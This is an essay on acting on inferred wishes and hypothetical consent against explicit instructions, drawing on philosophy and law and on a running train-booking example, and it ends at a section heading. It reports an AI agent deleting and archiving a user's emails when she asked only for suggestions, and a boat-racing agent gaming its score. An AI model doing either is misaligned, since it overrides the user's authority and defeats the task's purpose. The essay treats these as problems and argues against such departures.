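# Acting on what someone would have wanted instead of what they said: inferred wishes, hypothetical consent and explicit instructions

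## What does it mean to act on what someone would have wanted?

To act on what someone would have wanted is to make a decision for them as they would have made it, when they have not made it themselves. Families do this for relatives in hospital, and secretaries do it routinely when they manage other people's diaries. Philosophers discuss the practice as hypothetical consent, which is consent a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions, such as knowing some further fact. Lawyers encounter it in guardianship and in disputes over wills, and artificial intelligence researchers encounter it when they decide what a machine that works for someone should try to do.

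Acting on what someone would have wanted causes the least trouble when they left no instruction. It becomes contentious when they left a clear instruction and something then happened that they had not foreseen. Lawyers call the person who gives the instruction the principal and whoever acts for them the agent, and both terms fit whether the agent is a human or a computer program. An inferred wish is the agent's estimate of what the principal would want in the new situation. The dispute is over whether an inferred wish can ever justify going against what the principal said.

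### The train to Leeds

Mara has a meeting in Leeds on Tuesday. She tells her assistant to book the 9:10 train there, and is then busy with interviews all afternoon. Before booking, the assistant opens an email Mara has not yet read, in which the organiser moves the meeting to Thursday.

The assistant can book Tuesday as Mara told it to, but she probably has no use for that ticket. It can book the 9:10 on Thursday, which gets her to the meeting if the assistant has understood the trip correctly. It can book nothing, which saves the fare, but the cheap seats may sell out in the meantime and Mara may go on thinking she has a ticket. Or it can ask her, which interrupts her, and she may not answer in time.

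Thursday could be the wrong choice, even though it looks like the obvious guess. Suppose Mara had also agreed to see her sister in Leeds on Tuesday, and didn't tell the assistant because one Tuesday train served both purposes. With the Thursday ticket, she would get to the meeting but miss the visit. If the assistant had asked, she would have kept the Tuesday trip and bought a second ticket for Thursday, which the assistant hadn't considered.

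The assistant reasoned sensibly from the information it had, and it would have been right if Mara had no sister. Its inference failed because people give instructions for purposes they don't mention, and an email showing that one purpose has changed is no evidence about the others.

### Interpreting, filling a gap and departing

An agent who doesn't follow an instruction literally may be interpreting it, filling a gap in it or departing from it. Each needs a different justification, and much confusion comes from defending a departure as if it were an interpretation.

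Interpretation means working out what the instruction meant when the principal gave it. The jurist Francis Lieber gave the classic example in 1839, in a book on how to read legal and political texts. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands that the money is for the butcher, not a present, that the meat should be the kind the household normally uses for soup, that the usual butcher will do, and that the change should be returned. Lieber counted eight unspoken points. He thought spelling them out would not have helped, since each specification would have called for new ones. Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, attributes the order's apparent simplicity to assumptions that both people share and that still hold while the servant runs the errand. Mara's assistant interprets in the same way when it takes "Tuesday" to mean the coming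 Tuesday and "book" to mean one seat in her name.

Interpreting an instruction can even mean departing from its words. Greenawalt (1997), in *From the Bottom Up*, a study of everyday instructions from people in authority, gives the case of an employer who writes "3:00 a.m." for a shopping trip and plainly means the afternoon. In a harder case, an employer who often mixes up the days of the week has written "Monday", and her housekeeper thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that she meant Tuesday. Greenawalt thinks the housekeeper might still do well to go on Monday, because stating the day correctly was the employer's job and she will more easily forgive a mistake that follows her own words than a mistaken correction. So even where the only issue is what the principal meant, the most likely interpretation is not always the best one to act on.

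Gap-filling, which Lieber called construction, begins when an instruction doesn't settle what to do. As Klass (2015) explains in *Interpretation and Construction 1*, Lieber turned to construction when a text contradicted itself, when an unforeseen case arose, or when the plain meaning conflicted with a higher legal or moral rule. For unforeseen cases, he wanted conclusions "in the spirit though not within the letter of the text". In one of his examples, a man in America wills money to his nephew Thomas Cumming in England, not knowing that the nephew has died and left a child of the same name. Interpretation yields no heir, because the man meant the nephew. Lieber would give the money to the child, reasoning that the will shows a wish to benefit the English branch of the family.

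The soupmeat order can develop a gap too. In a longer version that Eskridge told at a conference and Greenawalt discusses, the employer goes away for months and leaves an order to fetch soupmeat every Monday from a particular store. The store burns down, so the housekeeper goes to another one, following as much of the order as is still possible. Mara's assistant would be filling a gap if the 9:10 had sold out and the assistant took the next train that morning.

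A departure is an act that goes against an instruction whose words and original meaning both cover the case. Booking Thursday is a departure because Mara said and meant Tuesday, and the Tuesday train still has seats. The email changed her reasons for travelling, but not what she had asked for.

In Eskridge's story, the absent employer also writes that she is worried about cholesterol and wants the children to eat more apples, oranges and bran. A butcher then tells the housekeeper that soupmeat is full of cholesterol, so the housekeeper buys chicken instead. If he and his employer had always understood "soupmeat" to mean beef, he has passed over the meat she asked for, though it was available. Greenawalt does not regard this as disobedience, but hesitates to call it compliance. Greenawalt argues that the housekeeper can be confident of doing what his employer would want only once he is satisfied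 that her silence about soupmeat was not a decision to keep it, and that chicken soup has everything that made beef soup worth having. Mara's assistant would have to check the same two things. The first condition holds, because Mara has not read the email and so cannot have decided to keep Tuesday in spite of its news, but the second fails because of the sister.

Booking Thursday could be described as following Mara's instruction, if what she "really" told the assistant to do was get her to the meeting. Greenawalt gives a similar example from basketball. A coach whose team leads by three points with twenty-four seconds left tells the players not to shoot. One of them, unguarded under the basket, takes a shot she almost never misses. She pursued the coach's objective if it was to win, but not if it was to keep the ball from the other team for as long as possible. Greenawalt accepts that no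 sharp line divides interpreting a directive from justifiably departing from it, and that only the cases at either end are clear. But in discussing the switch from beef to chicken, Greenawalt also points out that the employer's instructions were specific, not abstract. Mara's were specific too, since she named a train and a day. If agents may always appeal to a more general purpose, they never have to admit departing from an instruction, which is a good reason to hold them to the level of detail the principal used.

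### Kinds of consent

If Mara objects to the Thursday ticket, the assistant's defence will depend on what kind of consent, if any, it acted on. Four kinds are easy to confuse.

- Tacit consent is actual consent that a person gives by conduct or silence. The assistant writes "Meeting now Thursday, will move your train unless you object by noon", and Mara reads the message and lets noon pass.
- Standing permission is actual consent that a person gives in advance to a kind of departure. Mara said when she hired the assistant, "If plans change, use your judgement."
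- Hypothetical consent is consent that a person would have given under stated conditions. Mara has said nothing and knows nothing of the email, but would have agreed to Thursday if she had read it.
- Later approval comes after the act. Mara finds the Thursday ticket in her inbox that evening and is glad of it.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term "tacit consent" for conduct that makes a morally significant choice in a clear and uncoerced situation, so Mara's silence counts only if she saw the message and could easily have replied. The assistant can point to something Mara has done when it relies on tacit consent or standing permission, but only to a prediction about her when it relies on hypothetical consent.

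Later approval is a real act, but it comes too late to guide anyone. Most philosophers have dismissed it as a justification. Chwang (2009) defends it, arguing that the usual objections apply either to both later approval and consent given beforehand, or to neither. Even if Chwang is right, the assistant does not yet have Mara's approval when it acts and can only predict it. Later approval can also differ from hypothetical consent. Mara might have refused Thursday if the assistant had asked, but later be pleased with the ticket because her sister fell ill and cancelled.

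Greenawalt distinguishes an unexpressed wish, which the principal has but has not conveyed to the agent, from a hypothetical wish, which she would have if she considered the matter. Mara's wish to see her sister is unexpressed, while her wish to travel on Thursday is hypothetical until she reads the email. The agent often cannot tell which kind of wish it is guessing at. Greenawalt thinks expressed wishes usually carry more weight than either kind, and those contained in the instruction itself carry the most.

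### What an agent could be serving

Which ticket to choose depends on what the assistant is there to serve. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) listed six possible targets for an AI system that works for one person. They apply equally well to a human assistant, and they don't all lead to the same choice of train.

| Target | The agent does | In Mara's case |
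|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the principal tells it to do | Tuesday, 9:10 |
| Expressed intentions | what the principal intends it to do | Tuesday, unless her wider plan to attend the meeting counts as the intention |
| Revealed preferences | what the principal's behaviour shows they prefer | whatever she did when earlier meetings moved |
| Informed preferences | what the principal would want if rational and informed | Thursday, or both days once the sister comes in |
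| Interests | what is objectively best for the principal | possibly neither, if she badly needs a rest |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, by the individual's or society's standards | perhaps no Tuesday ticket at her employer's expense |

Gabriel argues for each target by pointing out a fault in the one before. Following instructions to the letter risks the fate of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel's modern example is a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the race. Serving intentions avoids this literalism, but a person can form an intention on bad information, as Mara did, and intentions may not cover unforeseen situations.

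Revealed preferences are appealing because the agent can observe them. But many different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour, a problem computer scientists call degeneracy. If Mara has taken the Tuesday train to Leeds ten times, she could be going for the meetings or to see her sister. Past behaviour also reveals little about what someone would want in rare situations, where an instruction is most likely to go wrong.

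"What she would have wanted" refers to an informed preference. Gabriel notes that an agent acting on informed preferences corrects the principal's preferences instead of just observing them, so it has to decide what information and how much rationality to add. The result can still be harmful, since a well-informed and perfectly logical person can want to hurt themselves or others. Mara's informed preference also depends on everything she knows plus the contents of the email, while the assistant knows the contents of the email and only a fraction of the rest. An agent in this position can get the preference wrong without any sign that it has done so.

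Following Mara's interests guards against self-harm, but she may not be entitled to everything that is in her interest. Gabriel therefore ends with values, where the difficulty is deciding whose values to use and who chooses them. Gabriel proposes combining the targets under moral principles, for instance by leaving people free to direct the agent as they like within limits that protect others.

Guardianship law makes a similar distinction between two standards for deciding on behalf of someone who cannot. The decision-maker must decide as the person would have decided under substituted judgment, and choose what is best for the person under best interests. Some laws count the person's wishes as part of their best interests, so the two standards can overlap.

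AI researchers do not always distinguish between values, goals and preferences. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that the literature used the terms interchangeably. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers rely heavily on preferences, including those they infer from users' clicks, despite an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour are not enough.

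### Loosely worded requests to software

People have long wanted to build software that goes by what users mean. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) traces this ambition to the "Do What I Mean" systems of 1970. For most of the time since, programs had little opportunity to work out what a user meant and act on it. A booking form cannot take account of a moved meeting, but an AI agent that reads Mara's email and holds her card details can, and it can buy the Thursday ticket while she is still in her interviews.

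The limits on such an agent are also vaguer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with traditional software, whose designers set a binary line between what is permitted and what is not. An agent built on a language model receives its authority mostly in ordinary sentences, which are ambiguous and depend on context, so it needs the kind of background knowledge that Lieber's servant had from living in the house. Speed makes the problem worse. Gabriel points out that people may be unable to give continuous direction to a system that works much faster than they do, and that it will have to act sensibly by default in situations nobody foresaw.

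Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped their authority in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 test runs. They open with a case in which no serious harm results. Emily asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. It returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails. She checks immediately and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent still wronged her, because she had asked for suggestions and it made the decision for her. The agent's defender would reply that Emily would have agreed to every deletion.

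## Does the fact that someone would have consented justify anything?

The defence of Emily's agent is that she would have agreed to every deletion. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact of this kind can justify anything. In hospitals it seems to. Doctors normally need permission to give a transfusion, but they give one to an unconscious patient who needs blood, because she would have agreed if she had been awake. Yet she has not agreed, and two objections suggest that the fact that she would have adds nothing to the case for treating her.

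### A hypothetical contract is no contract

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the first objection in reply to John Rawls. Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them in an "original position", an imagined meeting at which nobody knows their own talents, tastes or convictions. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin (1973) was willing to grant that they would, but he objected that the meeting never took place. When people sign a real contract, the signature is itself a reason to hold them to it, even if they misjudged their own interests. A hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so it gives no such reason.

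Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players find, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. Before the game, he would certainly have agreed to throw in the hand if this happened. In Dworkin's view, this shows only that the suggestion is fair and sensible, and if the player who refuses can answer that argument, he has nothing further to answer. Sometimes hypothetical agreement does not show even that much. On Monday the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. He was lucky that nobody made him the offer on Monday, but no court could fairly make him sell the painting for $100 on Wednesday.

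The objection depends on consent being the use of a normative power, an ability to change what others may do simply by deciding that they may. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), a qualified defence of hypothetical consent, David Enoch accepts that such powers have their usual effect only when someone exercises them. Similarly, a runner who would have won under other conditions does not get the medal. Emily had the power to let the agent delete her emails but never used it.

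Dworkin allowed an exception for the unconscious patient. Suppose a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man who would have consented, and the man later condemns the doctor, perhaps after a religious conversion. His hypothetical consent is important in justifying the doctor because his will was inclined towards the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances. He lost nothing by not being consulted. Mara's case fits this exception less well, because her only decision about the train points to Tuesday, and the assistant infers Thursday by adding a fact she doesn't have.

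Cynthia Stark accepts Dworkin's objection only in part. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, imagines someone who weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price. She would owe nothing, because hypothetical consent creates no obligation and gives nobody a right to enforce one. But Stark thinks it can still justify a principle by showing that people have reason to follow it voluntarily. Her *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* illustrates this with the card game Hearts. If the players would have agreed beforehand to ban hearts on the first trick, that shows the ban is a reasonable rule, but nobody may impose it on a player who never accepted it.

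Enoch reads Stark as holding that a person's hypothetical consent affects her own reasons for action but not how others may treat her. Stark was writing about moral and political principles, but the same distinction helps explain the train case. Mara would agree to Thursday if she read the email, and that gives her a reason to change her ticket. It doesn't follow that the assistant may change it for her.

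### The argument that hypothetical consent does no work

The poker game also illustrates the second objection. If the winning player would have agreed to the rule because it is fair, then its fairness is the argument for it, and his agreement merely follows from that fairness. Enoch calls the general form of this objection the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the unconscious patient, it has five steps.

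1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of the patient's hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

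The argument is a problem for Emily's agent. Emily would have agreed to the deletions because the emails were promotions she didn't need. If that was a good enough reason to delete them without asking, her hypothetical agreement adds nothing. If it wasn't, it is hard to see how her agreeing for that same reason could justify deleting them.

Enoch considers several quick responses and finds them inadequate. One is to deny the second step and hold that nothing lies behind the patient's consent. But people who appeal to hypothetical consent ask specifically what she would say if awake, informed or rational, presumably because she would then be more responsive to the considerations that matter, so those considerations must lie behind her answer.

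Another response is to question the third step. Perhaps the patient would have agreed for a bad reason, one that would have moved her without counting in favour of the treatment. Her reason then causes her hypothetical consent but does not justify it, and the phrase "in virtue of" changes meaning between the first step and the second. Enoch accepts that this may make the argument fail in some cases. The response doesn't help where the person would have consented for good reasons, which is what defenders of hypothetical consent usually claim.

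A more modest reply is to accept the conclusion and treat hypothetical consent as evidence. People who ask what Jesus would do may think only that he would be a reliable guide, not that his doing something makes it right. Similarly, if Mara would choose Thursday, that could be a sign that Thursday is the better ticket. Enoch reports Tom Dougherty's suggestion that hypothetical consent may be only evidence in low-stakes cases, such as gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop.

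On the evidential view, what a person would say is only evidence of what is good for her, so a doctor with better evidence about her good could disregard a refusal she would have given. Many people would resist that conclusion. Enoch objects that actual consent often does more than supply evidence, so anyone who wants hypothetical consent to play a similar role must also want it to be more than evidence. Enoch also thinks the only thing hypothetical consent could plausibly be evidence of is the person's deep commitments.

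The two objections together form a dilemma, which Enoch bases on a distinction drawn by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Consent can matter because it engages a person's will or because it reveals her reasons. If it matters because it engages her will, hypothetical consent fails to justify the act, since the patient's will would have been engaged but was not. If it matters because it reveals her reasons, those reasons can justify the act without hypothetical consent.

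### Whether it matters why she would have agreed

In his main reply to the Transitivity Argument, Enoch accepts the first four steps but rejects the move from the fourth to the fifth. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Suppose a biological effect occurs because some substance is soluble in water. Solubility depends on physical structure, but several different structures can make a substance soluble, and any of them would have produced the same effect. Solubility is then the better explanation because it picks out what all those cases have in common. Such a property, which philosophers call multiply realisable, can still explain the effect even though something else underlies it in each case.

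Hypothetical consent could be like solubility. The unconscious patient might have agreed because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors, because she enjoys life, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. Suppose treating her is permissible in roughly all the cases in which she would have agreed, whatever her reason, and in no others. Then her hypothetical consent helps justify treating her, even though she would have had some further reason for agreeing in each case. Actual consent works like this. Within limits, a neighbour who lends you a ladder makes it permissible to use it, whatever her reasons.

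This reply removes an obstacle but does not show that hypothetical consent matters, as Enoch acknowledges. How well it works also depends on the condition under which the person would have consented. It works well for "if she had been awake". It also works well for "if he had known the bridge was unsafe", an example loosely based on John Stuart Mill, because nobody needs to know why the man would have turned back. It works less well for "if he had been rational", since asking what a rational person would agree to may already be asking what good reasons there are. What the consent is supposed to achieve matters too. The patient's love of life might be a reason to give her blood, while only the fact that she would have agreed makes it permissible.

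Even if the reply works, it is of limited use to someone like Mara's assistant. The assistant can't tell directly whether she would agree. It infers her agreement from one of her reasons, the meeting, and misses the other, her sister. The reasons behind someone's consent may not matter morally, given multiple realisability, but an agent who must infer consent from them still has to get them right.

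Stark answers the same objection by arguing that the ban on early hearts is reasonable because ideal card-players who want an interesting and challenging game would choose it, not the other way round. On this account, the ban has no further standard to meet. Stark openly assumes that neither God nor nature supplies an independent order of value. That is easy to accept for card games but harder to accept for the patient, whose loss of blood seems bad for her whatever anyone, real or ideal, would choose.

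### When imagining consent can replace the real thing

Dworkin's objection still needs an answer. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which is no use to a thirsty person, and then asks why the hypothetical can't replace the real thing in that case and whether it ever can.

Philosophers often idealise, replacing someone's actual response with the response they would have under better conditions. For example, the theory that being red is just looking red implies that a white wall under a red lamp is red. The natural fix is to say that red things are those that would look red to normal observers in good light. Whether this fix is legitimate depends on why anyone wanted to tie colour to appearance. It may be fine if the reason is compatible with imagined observers, but if the reason had to do with how things look to actual people, the revised theory abandons what made the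 original attractive.

Enoch turns this into a general test. Idealising is legitimate when it is independently motivated and the motivation fits the reason people care about the actual thing. People look for water to quench their thirst, which hypothetical water can't do. Applying the test to consent requires knowing why actual consent matters, and Enoch expects the answer to differ between contexts.

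### Five patients

Enoch investigates what consent protects by comparing five patients who will die without a transfusion. The first is a conscious Christian Scientist who refuses it because of her religious commitments. The second, also conscious, refuses it because he is terrified of needles. The third and fourth are their unconscious counterparts, who have said nothing but would have refused for the same reasons. The fifth is unconscious and would gladly have agreed.

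Enoch thinks it is permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to treat both the unconscious patient who would have agreed and the unconscious patient who fears needles. Enoch is unsure about the other three cases, but is confident that treating a Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating a patient who fears needles, whether both are conscious or both are unconscious.

The most obvious account of hypothetical consent cannot explain this pattern. If we ask what each unconscious patient would have said when awake, the needle-anxious man and the Christian Scientist would both have refused. Asking what they would have said if rational doesn't help, because we can stipulate that a rational version of either would have accepted the blood. Asking how they will feel afterwards doesn't help either, because a Christian Scientist might be happy to wake up alive if her religion forbids accepting a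 transfusion but doesn't hold that having had one is bad. Enoch thinks treating her would still be more troubling than treating the man.

Judith Jarvis Thomson offered a rival explanation in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). According to Enoch, she holds that if doctors should not give the Christian Scientist blood, it is because surviving by a means he strongly opposes would be bad for him. The patient's good would then settle the matter, and hypothetical consent would be unnecessary. Enoch replies that we can imagine a believer for whom survival would be good overall, and who would even admit it. This believer objects to the treatment because it is forbidden, and something can be forbidden even if it is good for us.

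Enoch's own explanation is that the two refusals differ in depth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood, wants to go on wanting that, and wants to act on it. The needle-anxious man wants to refuse blood just as intensely, but would be glad to lose the desire and would prefer not to act on it. Overriding her refusal therefore attacks something central to who she is, whereas he regards his own desire to refuse as an affliction. Enoch remarks that if the man faints, the main problem with treating him is over, but if the woman faints, at least one main problem remains.

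These judgements rest on intuition, and Enoch concedes that another explanation might fit them equally well. In all five cases, the transfusion also saves a life, which is a strong reason to act. It is hard to know how far the judgements apply to a deleted email or a train ticket, where the agent would do much less good to outweigh the principal's objection.

The case of the unconscious needle-anxious man also suggests that acting for someone takes more than predicting their answer. A doctor who correctly predicts that he would have said no may treat him anyway. If Enoch is right, the answer that counts is the one the man would give without the desires he disowns, and somebody has to decide which desires those are. In a footnote, Enoch warns that we may not want the state to sort its citizens' commitments into central and peripheral ones. People might not want an assistant to do this either.

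### The salt

The example of the five patients shows one thing that consent protects, and Enoch shows another with the example of a father and daughter at dinner. The daughter worries about her father's health and won't pass him the salt. He appreciates her concern and understands the risk, but he insists, because it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she violates his autonomy, even though no deep commitment of his is at stake and he can write his life story perfectly well without the salt. He should have the last say on how much salt goes on his dinner.

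Enoch calls the concern here sovereignty, and the concern in the Christian Scientist's case nonalienation. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, defines a person as autonomous in the sense of nonalienation to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine a matter, and in the sense of sovereignty if she has the last word on it. The two usually go together, but a paternalistic intervention may bring a weak-willed person's life closer to her own commitments and still violate her sovereignty.

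The test for idealising gives a different result for each concern. If consent matters in some case because treatment should fit a person's deep commitments, then what she would have agreed to with those commitments foremost in mind can substitute for her actual consent. Hypothetical consent can't do this if consent matters because the decision is hers to make. The father has decided to have salt, so what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

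The five patients now fall into place.

| Patient | Sovereignty | Nonalienation |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious, Christian Scientist | a transfusion overrides her decision | and goes against a deep commitment |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | a transfusion overrides his decision | but not a commitment he identifies with |
| Unconscious, Christian Scientist | no present decision to override | a transfusion goes against a deep commitment |
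| Unconscious, afraid of needles | no present decision to override | no deep commitment against it |
| Unconscious, would have agreed | no present decision to override | no deep commitment against it |

The distinction also explains why Dworkin's objection is so persuasive. Contracts mainly involve sovereignty, because people make them to settle matters by their own decision. Enoch thinks political authority mainly involves sovereignty too, and concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make a government legitimate. A dictatorship would be illegitimate even if its policies matched everyone's deepest commitments. Enoch also holds that in sex, where sovereignty matters most, no claim about what a person would have agreed to can make up for an actual refusal.

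The negative half of this result is more secure than the positive half. In the later article, Enoch grants that having the power to change what others may do by consenting is almost identical to being sovereign. It is therefore almost true by definition that an unexercised power cannot serve sovereignty, though people can still disagree about which decisions belong to a person and how much it matters that they do. The positive half is open to dispute. *Flawed Consent*, a page on Enoch's website, calls the claim that hypothetical consent can sometimes take the place of actual consent "much more controversial" than the same claim about tacit consent.

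### Instructions

A competent principal who tells an agent what to do exercises sovereignty over the matter. Mara's travel is hers to decide, just as the father's salt is his. While she can still answer a message, the assistant cannot substitute "she would have agreed" for her agreement. Hypothetical consent can serve only the concern for nonalienation, which is seldom at stake in everyday instructions because they mostly don't involve deep commitments. Hardly anyone, for example, has a deep commitment to travelling on a Thursday. When an instruction does involve a deep commitment, the agent may well not know about it, as with Mara's sister.

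A defender of the assistant could object that Mara never made the decision it would be overriding. The father insisted on the salt knowing the health risk, whereas Mara chose Tuesday without knowing that the meeting had moved. This difference weakens the claim that the assistant must book Tuesday regardless, but it doesn't entitle the assistant to decide for her. Whether to change the plan is another decision about her own trip, and if her sovereignty covers the first decision, it covers this one too. The assistant respects that sovereignty by telling her that the meeting has moved. In Japa Pallikkathayil's example, a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking, which shows that people can care about being asked even when they would have said yes.

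According to *Rights and Wronging*, a handout on moral rights, hypothetical consent becomes relevant only when actual consent is not reasonably obtainable, meaning that nobody can request and receive it by permissible means without too great a burden. It does not authorise doctors to transfuse a conscious, competent patient whom they could easily have asked. When it applies, it takes absolute priority over the person's interests, so an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who would refuse blood has a claim against transfusion that her own good cannot outweigh.

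A principal may also give an instruction and then become unreachable, like the needle-anxious man who refuses blood and then faints. Enoch says that sovereignty is no longer relevant "in the same way" once patients are unconscious, and holds that the man's fainting removes the main problem with treating him. This seems right for people who never decided anything, but it is less convincing for a man who refused while he still could. If he had also signed a card refusing blood in case he fainted, he would already have decided about exactly the situation the doctors face. An agent whose principal left a clear instruction for later and then became unreachable is in much the same position as those doctors.

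Hypothetical consent may still affect how serious it is to depart from what someone said, even if it doesn't make the departure permissible. Enoch draws a comparison with boxing. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong may hold that a boxer's consent doesn't make it permissible to punch him, but will probably agree that punching him without it would be worse. Hypothetical consent could make a similar difference. Enoch reports a related point that Arthur Kuflik made against Thomson in 2009, that hypothetical consent can be morally relevant even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for any moral status. So an agent wrongs Emily less by deleting promotions she would have deleted herself than by deleting letters she would have kept.

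The fact that someone would have consented might do more than reduce the blame for departing from their instructions. Enoch suggests, with some hesitation, that a consideration that makes any moral difference may be decisive in some possible case. If so, a departure could be permissible solely because the principal would have agreed to it, although such a case would be hard to find when the principal is competent and within reach.

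### The wrong note and the weak-willed believer

An example that Enoch credits to the philosopher Peter Railton tests the claim that sovereignty leaves no room for hypothetical attitudes. A composer has apparently made a mistake in a score. Musicians who correct it seem to respect her sovereignty as well as her deep commitments, because the note on the page is not the one she decided on. Enoch concludes that sovereignty may itself call for some gentle idealisation. But if the composer is in the room and insists that the note is right, the musicians can no longer claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. They might still say they are serving her deeper musical commitments, to which she is being disloyal.

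The correction is an interpretation in the same sense as Lieber's servant's reading of the order for soupmeat, and it gives little support for departing from instructions. Mara meant to write "Tuesday". Her case is more like that of a composer who wrote a fast passage for a particular pianist and now has a slower one. The composer might well want to simplify the passage, but she meant every note in it. A pianist who simplifies it without asking has made a new decision on her behalf.

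The other example tests whether hypothetical consent adds any justification beyond what deep commitments already provide. A reader of Enoch's account might suspect that the Christian Scientist's commitment protects her, and that what she would have said is only a sign of it. Enoch first replies that the two accounts hardly conflict. The doctor's reason for holding back is not Christian Science doctrine, which the doctor presumably rejects, and a Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim based on a different doctrine. In both cases, the refusal expresses the patient's own deep commitment, and the patient would act on that commitment in suitable conditions.

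The accounts diverge over a weak-willed believer, a case Enoch credits to Alec Walen. This man is as devoted to Christian Science as anyone, but faced with death he would give in and ask for a transfusion. If he is conscious and asks, Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him, perhaps because the decision is his. If he is unconscious, his commitment is a reason against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent is a reason for it. Enoch finds no clear answer. The most plausible view may be that the weak-willed believer differs from both the firm believer, who would have refused, and the unbeliever, who would have agreed without any conflict. If so, commitment and hypothetical consent both matter.

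The same conflict can arise over a travel booking. Suppose Mara has given up flying on principle and has told her assistant never to book her a flight, even when the trains aren't running. One day they aren't, and the assistant is sure that she would reluctantly agree to fly if it called her. If it calls and she agrees, it should book the flight, just as the doctors should listen to the conscious believer. If it can't reach her, "what she would have wanted" could mean either what she would choose if asked or what her principle requires, and these lead to opposite actions. Her instruction agrees with her principle, and the only argument for booking the flight is a prediction that she would give in.

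### Whether a good guess could make the last say unnecessary

Enoch leaves open how sovereignty and nonalienation are related. Perhaps nonalienation is what matters, and having the last say is valuable only because people who have it usually end up with lives that fit their commitments. If so, an agent that was very good at recognising what suited Mara could claim to provide the same benefit with less effort on her part.

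Enoch's later work on nudging suggests a reply. To nudge people is to steer their choices without taking any option away, for instance by changing which one they see first. In *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024), Enoch argues that a nudge need not violate either value, since the person keeps the last say and may end up with something that suits her values. But her having the last say is no longer the reason she gets what suits her. Enoch holds that the full value of autonomy lies partly in this connection, as the value of an achievement lies partly in succeeding through one's own ability.

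An assistant that books Thursday against Mara's instruction goes further than a nudge, since it also takes the final decision away from her. If it guesses well, she will be on the right train because of her assistant's perceptiveness rather than her own choice. How much that matters for one ticket is debatable, and Mara might not mind, but it would matter more if the assistant made most of her decisions this way.

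## Which hypothetical question should the agent ask?

Even an assistant that guesses well has to know which question it is answering. People who ask "What would Mara want?" may mean what she would want if she had read one email, if she knew everything and reasoned perfectly, or if she were looking back next week.

The differences between the hypothetical questions are easy to miss because their answers agree in simple cases. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky offers four explanations of why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be happier opening box B. He would look back on box A with regret and on box B with satisfaction. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named box A only because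 he guessed wrong. And he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

For Fred, these questions have the same answer, because he wants only the diamond. Mara wanted both to attend the meeting and to see her sister, so for her the answers differ. If she had known that the meeting had moved, she would have bought two tickets. But which trip would make her happier, and which she would regret, depends partly on how the meeting and the visit go.

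### If she had known one fact

The smallest hypothetical change is to give the principal one missing fact and keep everything else about her the same. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

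Mill allows this only within narrow limits. If the bridge is merely risky, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think.

In Mara's case, the question is what she would want if she had read the organiser's email. The true answer is both tickets, but an assistant that doesn't know about the sister will answer "Thursday". Under Mill's limits, it shouldn't act on that answer, because the email makes it certain that the meeting has moved but not that the Tuesday trip has become pointless, and the assistant has time to message her. Mill's bystander only stops the man long enough to tell him about the bridge, and the man can still cross it if he wants to. Waiting an hour before buying any ticket would similarly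 leave the choice to Mara. Buying the Thursday ticket would go further, because the assistant would be making a new choice for her.

One objection is that the agent chooses which fact to add. The assistant adds the new date because that is the fact it has. If it also knew that the Thursday trains were on strike, it would get a different answer, and an agent that favoured a particular outcome could pick a fact that led to it. One reply is that the agent should add every relevant fact it has and remember that it lacks others. Philosophers who write about well-being have often gone much further and imagined a person who has all the facts.

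### If she had known everything

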